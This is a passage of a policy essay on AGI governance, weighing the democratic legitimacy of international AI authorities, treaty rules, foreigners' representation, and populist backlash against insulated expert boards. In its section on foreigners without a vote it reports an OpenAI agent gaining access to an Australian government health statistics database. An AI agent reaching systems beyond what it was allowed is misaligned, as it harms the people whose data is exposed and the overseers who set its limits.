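Dahl thought it unlikely that international organizations could ever be democratic. In *Can International Organizations Be Democratic?* (1999), he points out that citizens have little control over foreign policy even in old democracies, because the issues are remote and leaders usually decide before the public has formed a view. If voters can barely control their own diplomats, they will have even less control over an organization that many countries' diplomats run together. He calls such organizations "bureaucratic bargaining systems". Dahl concludes that countries should weigh the loss of democracy when deciding whether to join, not that they should never join.

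His argument may apply less strongly to AI than to subjects like fisheries treaties, because people use AI every day and have opinions about it. But an authority would spend much of its time on questions like how to define a training run, and for those his description seems accurate.

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane (2006) argue that a global institution can deserve support without global democracy, which they think isn't possible for now. To deserve support, the institution must have the continuing consent of democratic states, respect basic human rights, do more good than any feasible alternative, and follow its own rules. It must also give outsiders enough information to judge it and be willing to revise its aims.

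The US–China council might do well on benefits, because a halt that only one of the two countries observed would soon fail. It does worse on consent, since other democracies could join the agreement but would have no vote unless the council admitted them. It also does badly on information, because the plan relies partly on both countries' intelligence agencies to find hidden chips, and outsiders couldn't check much of what the agencies found. Publishing the inspectors' methods and the number of violations would help without revealing where the intelligence came from.

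Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, identify seven ways to hold power to account across borders without a global electorate, including lawsuits, budget control, peer criticism and damage to reputation. They also distinguish the people who gave an organization its power from the people its decisions affect, who may have given it none. The two drafts that would restrict AI treat these groups differently in their funding rules. Only the council's members pay the regular budget of the US–China agreement, so only they can threaten to withhold money. Under *Article III*, every member contributes, on a scale based on the UN's.

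Grant and Keohane also argue that powerful states are usually harder to hold accountable than international organizations. Governments can cut the IAEA's budget or replace its director general, but Barbados cannot cut the United States' budget or replace its president. An undemocratic international authority might therefore still be more accountable to most of the world than the national governments that now make decisions about AGI.

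### Rules that are hard to change

In 1999 the IAEA's members approved an amendment to enlarge its board from 35 seats to 43. Two thirds of them must ratify it, and more than 25 years later it still hasn't taken effect. If an AI treaty took as long to amend, its limits would be obsolete long before anyone could correct them.

Both drafts for restricting AI therefore let the director-general change some limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. *Article III* requires only a majority for approval, but the US–China agreement lets either country block it, so a tighter limit that Beijing or Washington opposed would last at most thirty days.

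The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, offers a slower but better-tested method. A two-thirds vote of its members, including majorities of both rich and developing countries, can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. The new limits bind every member, including those that voted against them, without another round of ratification. The drawback is that a country's legislature may never vote on a rule that binds it.

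The United States would be harder to bind by treaty. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that limits agreed under the Montreal Protocol after the United States had ratified it were not law that American courts could enforce. An AGI authority's orders would probably need a statute and an American official to enforce them, and since *Slaughter* the president can fire the head of any agency that enforces them. Congress can also override a treaty in domestic law. A treaty would therefore insulate the authority from voters in small countries much more than from the American president.

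Forethought favors an interim agreement, which permanent arrangements would replace within five years of AGI's arrival or by 2045, whichever comes first. That is safer than a permanent treaty, but five years with AGI could be long enough for one member to stop needing the others.

### Foreigners without a vote

Supporters of an international authority have a strong reply to these complaints: AI can already affect people who can't vote for the politicians regulating it. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government health statistics database, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Australians can't vote for the American politicians who decide what OpenAI may release. In July UN Secretary-General António Guterres called AI an experiment on societies "without a plan and without consent", according to the UN's *Secretary-General,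 at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety*.

Making a national authority more democratic doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a release would bring Americans a gain of 10 and cause an expected loss of 30, spread evenly across everyone in the world. Americans are about 4 percent of humanity, so their share of the loss is 1.2. A government that served its voters perfectly would approve the release, and the world would have an expected net loss of 20.

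An international body would correct this only if its members bore enough of the loss. If the gain of 10 went to the United States and China together, their joint share of the loss would be about 6.4, so a council that faithfully served both populations would still approve. Adding India would raise the members' share of the loss to about 11.7, which is more than the gain, so the council would refuse. A council can also ban too much for the same reason. If a new medicine would mostly help people in poor countries, a council of rich countries might block it because they were unwilling to give up enough of their own comfort.

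The reply therefore rebuts the claim that national control is democratic simply because the nation votes, but it doesn't justify the proposals that leave most foreigners out. Including them is also difficult, because many of their governments don't allow free elections, so they would be represented by people they didn't choose. That may still be better than no representation, since a dictator would usually want his country to survive, though he might be much less concerned about AI that helps governments watch their citizens.

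A national authority could also take foreigners' interests and views into account without giving them a vote. Congress could require it to count foreign deaths in its risk limit, warn other governments about dangerous models, and let those governments submit evidence before a release. The authority would have to explain its decisions to foreigners, but they couldn't overrule it.

Governments could also use access to their markets as leverage. At the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley agreed that her government should have a kill switch to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and said it "has to be a condition of the sale". President Emmanuel Macron of France argued that companies should have to accept shared safety principles to enter markets. The EU's market is large enough for it to insist on such conditions, but Barbados would need many other buyers to make the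 same demand. A kill switch would also work only on models used in Barbados, so it couldn't stop somebody abroad from using a model to attack the country's banks.

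## Popular backlash against government by experts

Voters who can't dismiss an authority's members can still elect politicians who promise to dismantle it. An AGI authority's insulation might therefore provoke a backlash that ends its independence. Defenders of independent agencies answer that politicians attack any agency that obstructs them, whatever the public thinks of it. If so, making the AGI authority less insulated would not protect it.

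### What populists and technocrats share

In *Will vs. Reason*, Caramani (2017) defines populism as the claim that the unconstrained will of the people must guide politics. Technocracy gives that role to experts, who are supposed to find objective solutions to a society's problems. Both compete with party democracy, in which parties offer rival programs and voters choose between them.

Caramani argues that populism and technocracy have a lot in common. Both assume that a country has a single common interest, which someone can discover without bargaining between groups. Both regard parties as a distortion, and neither leaves much room for accountability. Populist leaders claim to embody the people, who would have no reason to punish themselves, and technocrats think voters can't judge their work. The main difference is that people are supposed to trust populist leaders for resembling them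 and technocrats for being different from them.

In Caramani's account, technocrats hold power because they choose a society's goals as well as the means of reaching them. An AGI board would hold this kind of power if it set its own risk limit, but not if it applied a limit set by Congress. A president who abolished a technocratic board in the people's name might be no more accountable than its members were.

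### Resentment or obstruction

One explanation blames the backlash on taking decisions out of politics. *Technopopulism*, by the political theorists Christopher Bickerton and Carlo Invernizzi Accetti, describes how centrist parties came to compete over competence while largely agreeing on where the country should go. This left a void that populist parties filled, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review*. Something similar could happen with AI. If both main American parties said that AI limits were a matter for the board, voters who disliked the limits could turn only to politicians who attacked the board itself.

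The rival explanation is that politicians attack independent bodies for obstructing them, and invoke the will of the people because it is a more appealing justification. For example, Trump tried to fire Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook while he was demanding lower interest rates.

If insulation itself causes resentment, the most insulated bodies should draw the most attacks. If the attacks are instead a response to obstruction, they should come from governments of many kinds, which would mostly push for whatever helps them in the short run.

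### Pressure on central banks

The economist Carola Binder (2021), in *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, searched regular country reports for signs that governments were pressuring 118 central banks between 2010 and 2018. About 10 percent of the banks faced reported pressure in an average year, nearly always to loosen monetary policy. Binder (2024), in *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence*, used data extended into 2019 and found that 39 percent had faced reported pressure at least once.

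Legal independence made almost no difference to how often central banks faced pressure. Turkey's central bank was around the 90th percentile for legal independence, yet it faced pressure in 60 percent of the quarters studied. This counts against the simplest version of the resentment theory. The pressure was nearly always for easier money, which fits the obstruction theory well.

Binder found that political pressure on central banks was about twice as common under populist leaders as under others. That comparison covers only 32 central banks, 19 of them in countries whose leaders were at least somewhat populist, so some of the difference could be due to chance. The strongest predictor of pressure in the data was having a nationalist leader or ruling party.

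Political pressure on central banks often works. Michael Gavin and Mark Manger found that the most populist governments can get interest rates lowered by 0.3 percentage points through public attacks, without changing the law, according to Central Banking's *Populists can pressure central banks to cut rates, paper finds*. On a $300,000 loan with a floating rate, that would save the borrower about $900 a year. Binder found that inflation tended to rise even after a bank had reportedly resisted, perhaps because people expected it to give in eventually. AI companies might likewise spend less on meeting a board's safety rules if they expected the president to overrule the board, even if it never backed down.

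Researchers disagree about whether populists also weaken the legal independence of central banks. Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan, in *Populism and central bank independence*, studied about 60 countries from 1996 to 2018. When populist rhetoric grew within a country, legal independence was lower by 4.6 percentage points on one index and 11.7 on another, but central bank governors were no more likely to lose their jobs early. Thies (2022), in *Populism and Central Bank Independence*, used different measures and concluded that contemporary populism is not a direct threat to central bank independence, though left-wing populism may reduce legal independence.

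Central bank independence has generally survived. Eijffinger and de Haan (2026), in *Central bank independence*, cite a count of reforms after 2016 in which 35 increased independence and 7 reduced it. A backlash can also change a central bank without destroying it. In 2018 New Zealand replaced its central bank's single inflation target with a dual mandate and gave interest-rate decisions to a committee that included a Treasury representative. A party with populist tendencies strongly influenced the reform, which parliament passed in the ordinary way.

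These studies show that populists put more pressure on central banks than other politicians do. They can't show that insulating central banks caused the rise of populists, because so many countries made their central banks more independent in the same decades. A narrower version of the resentment theory remains plausible. Binder suggests that central banks lost public trust after the 2008 crisis partly because their unconventional policies had more obvious winners and losers. An AGI board would face that problem from the start if its decisions eliminated jobs or delayed a medicine.

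### Health agencies after the pandemic

The pandemic tested public patience more than interest rates did, because health officials closed schools and businesses. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87 percent in April 2020 to 73 percent in October 2023. Among Republicans it fell from 85 to 61 percent. Most Americans still had that much confidence, but politicians could win votes from those who didn't.

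By September 2021, with the pandemic still going on, legislators in at least 26 states had passed laws that permanently weakened public health powers, according to Kaiser Health News. Ohio's legislators overrode their governor's veto of a bill that let them cancel health orders.

The officials who lost these powers were often easy to fire. Ohio's governor could fire the state's health director, and the president could fire the head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). People resented the orders even though elected politicians controlled the officials who issued them, so letting politicians fire an AGI authority's leaders at will would not protect it from a backlash. Ohio's law also shows that legislators can respond by adding an override while leaving the agency in place.

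Gillian SteelFisher and colleagues surveyed 4,208 American adults in February 2022 about why they trusted health agencies. People with high trust cited clear, science-based advice and the supply of tests and vaccines more than they cited success in controlling the virus. People with less trust mainly said the advice was inconsistent or influenced by politics. The survey relied on people's own explanations, and they may have been partly justifying opinions they held for other reasons.

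Political control can damage trust too. In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee, saying this would restore public confidence. In polls by KFF, a health research organization, the share of Americans who trusted the CDC for reliable vaccine information fell from 63 percent in September 2023 to 50 percent in September 2025. Trust had started falling before the dismissals, so they can't explain the whole decline, but they didn't produce the quick recovery Kennedy had promised.

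### AI in the 2026 elections

American voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures in the November 2026 elections, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that voters in ten states backed restrictions and that their concerns included electricity costs and local control. Opponents probably chose places where they expected to win, so the results may overstate national opposition to data centers.

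CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities in national polls opposed having a data center in their community, and that the subject was a major factor for more than half of voters. It was not the most important factor, however: in PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters chose the economy as the top issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy.

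*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) partly credits anger over data centers for the Democrats winning control of Congress. That is hard to establish from the exit polls. Most opponents of data centers voted for Democrats, but many would have anyway, and most Republican opponents still voted for Republicans. Data centers may have mattered more in particular states. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that in Texas, the winning Democratic candidate for senator wanted to end a tax exemption for data centers, and the winning candidate for governor had called for a moratorium on them.

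Campaigns clearly believed concern about AI and technology companies would win votes. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democrats or their allies ran advertisements about holding technology companies accountable, compared with two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. It cites estimates of up to $60 million in spending, or about $440,000 a race. Tech Oversight campaigns against large technology companies and openly wanted the Democrats to win, so it had a reason to make the trend look decisive. But *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) reports a separate $4 million ad purchase in late October to test anxiety about AI in four competitive House races.

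The results for candidates backed by the AI industry are harder to interpret. Two groups linked to Leading the Future, the network that wants light regulation, spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". However, the heavy losses that Stan reports among AI-backed Republicans affected both this network and the one that wants stronger safeguards, and Republicans in general had a bad year. Alex Bores's defeat in New York was not a vote against AI regulation, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

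Little of this anger was directed at experts. Tech Oversight found that the most common advertisements linked technology companies and data centers to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. An organizer in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters saw the people closing their schools "also giving billions to data centers". Someone who objects to that might welcome a strict regulator or suspect that the companies would soon control it.

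### Whom people want to regulate AI

Much of the public wants AI to be regulated more than it is now. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80 percent of American adults favored keeping rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, and 72 percent wanted independent experts to test AI systems. In an October 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, 64 percent thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was shown to be safe.

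*People Haven't Had Enough of Experts*, a later paper by Caramani and Eri Bertsou, sorts citizens of nine European democracies into technocratic, populist and party-democratic groups, so people can distrust politicians without distrusting experts. The American polls show clear support for having experts test AI, but they don't show that people would accept being governed by a board they couldn't vote out.

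Americans also have little confidence in those who would enforce the rules. In Pew's 2024 survey, 62 percent of American adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. In a 2025 Pew survey, with Trump in office, 54 percent of Republicans but only 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. An authority under close presidential control would probably lose one party's trust and gain the other's whenever the presidency changed parties. Support for an insulated board might be steadier, unless people came to see the board as belonging to the president who appointed most of its members.

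These polls also complicate the usual argument for insulation, that politicians would approve risky models to please voters. Many voters currently want more caution than the government has shown, so a board insulated from them might lose a source of pressure for safety while companies kept lobbying it. Voters could want less caution once they depend on a particular model, because restricting it would then take away something they use.

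### How a board could earn support

Good results alone probably wouldn't prevent a backlash, since nobody sees the disasters a board prevents. SteelFisher's findings suggest that the board should also do things people can notice. For example, it could warn hospitals about a weakness that a new model had exposed and help them fix it before attackers used it.

Explanation also has limits. Binder writes that central banks find it hard to reach households, while politicians are often good at it, and suggests that a single explicit target might attract less political pressure than two. By the same reasoning, Congress might better protect an AGI board by setting one public risk limit than by giving it a long list of aims. The board would still have to change its advice as models changed, which people may mistake for inconsistency. It could make this less likely by publishing in advance what evidence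 would lead it to tighten or relax a restriction.

An expiry date for the board would give its opponents a lawful chance to change or end it, so they would have less reason to harass its members in the meantime. It would also give opponents a fixed date to campaign around. Congress could avoid setting that date just before an election, but it couldn't prevent the renewal vote from coming soon after an unpopular decision.

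Public participation could reduce backlash if people could see that it affected decisions. Georgia elects its utility commissioners, and in November 2025 voters replaced two of them after a campaign about rising electricity bills, so they could punish the officials without attacking the commission. Electing the members of an AGI board would give up its insulation, but the public could still have a formal role in setting the risk limit, through hearings or a citizens' assembly whose proposals Congress had to vote on. Consulting the public after the board had decided might do more harm than not consulting it at all.

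### Backlash during an emergency

Suppose the board halts a popular model because it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that criminals are about to use it to attack the power grid. Businesses lose a service they rely on, and a month passes without an attack. Many people will conclude that the board exaggerated. But if the halt was certain to prevent the attack, a quiet month is equally likely whether or not one was planned, so the chance that one was planned is still 50 percent. If the halt would have prevented only half of such attacks, the chance falls to about 33 percent. In either case, the losses from the halt keep growing, and the board may have no public evidence to justify them.

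A health agency in this position needs millions of people to cooperate, while an AGI board might need only a few companies to obey, as long as the model runs in their data centers. Public anger would not immediately undo the halt, but it would pressure politicians to reverse it. Since *Slaughter*, a president could fire the members the same day, and companies that expected this might delay complying. If the model's weights were already public, the board would need cooperation from everyone who had a copy, so a loss of trust would directly weaken its response.

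Congress would also help the board here by setting limits on emergency orders in advance. An outside team that had seen the secret evidence could confirm that the danger was real without revealing how to exploit it. People would be more likely to believe that team if they had heard of it before the emergency.

Backlash could also come from voters who had wanted stricter rules. If the board approved a model that then caused a disaster, they might demand a ban on advanced AI and the removal of everyone who had approved the model. Removing those members might be justified, but if the disaster was still going on, Congress would also need someone who understood the model well enough to stop it. Congress could let career staff carry out shutdowns while it replaced the board.
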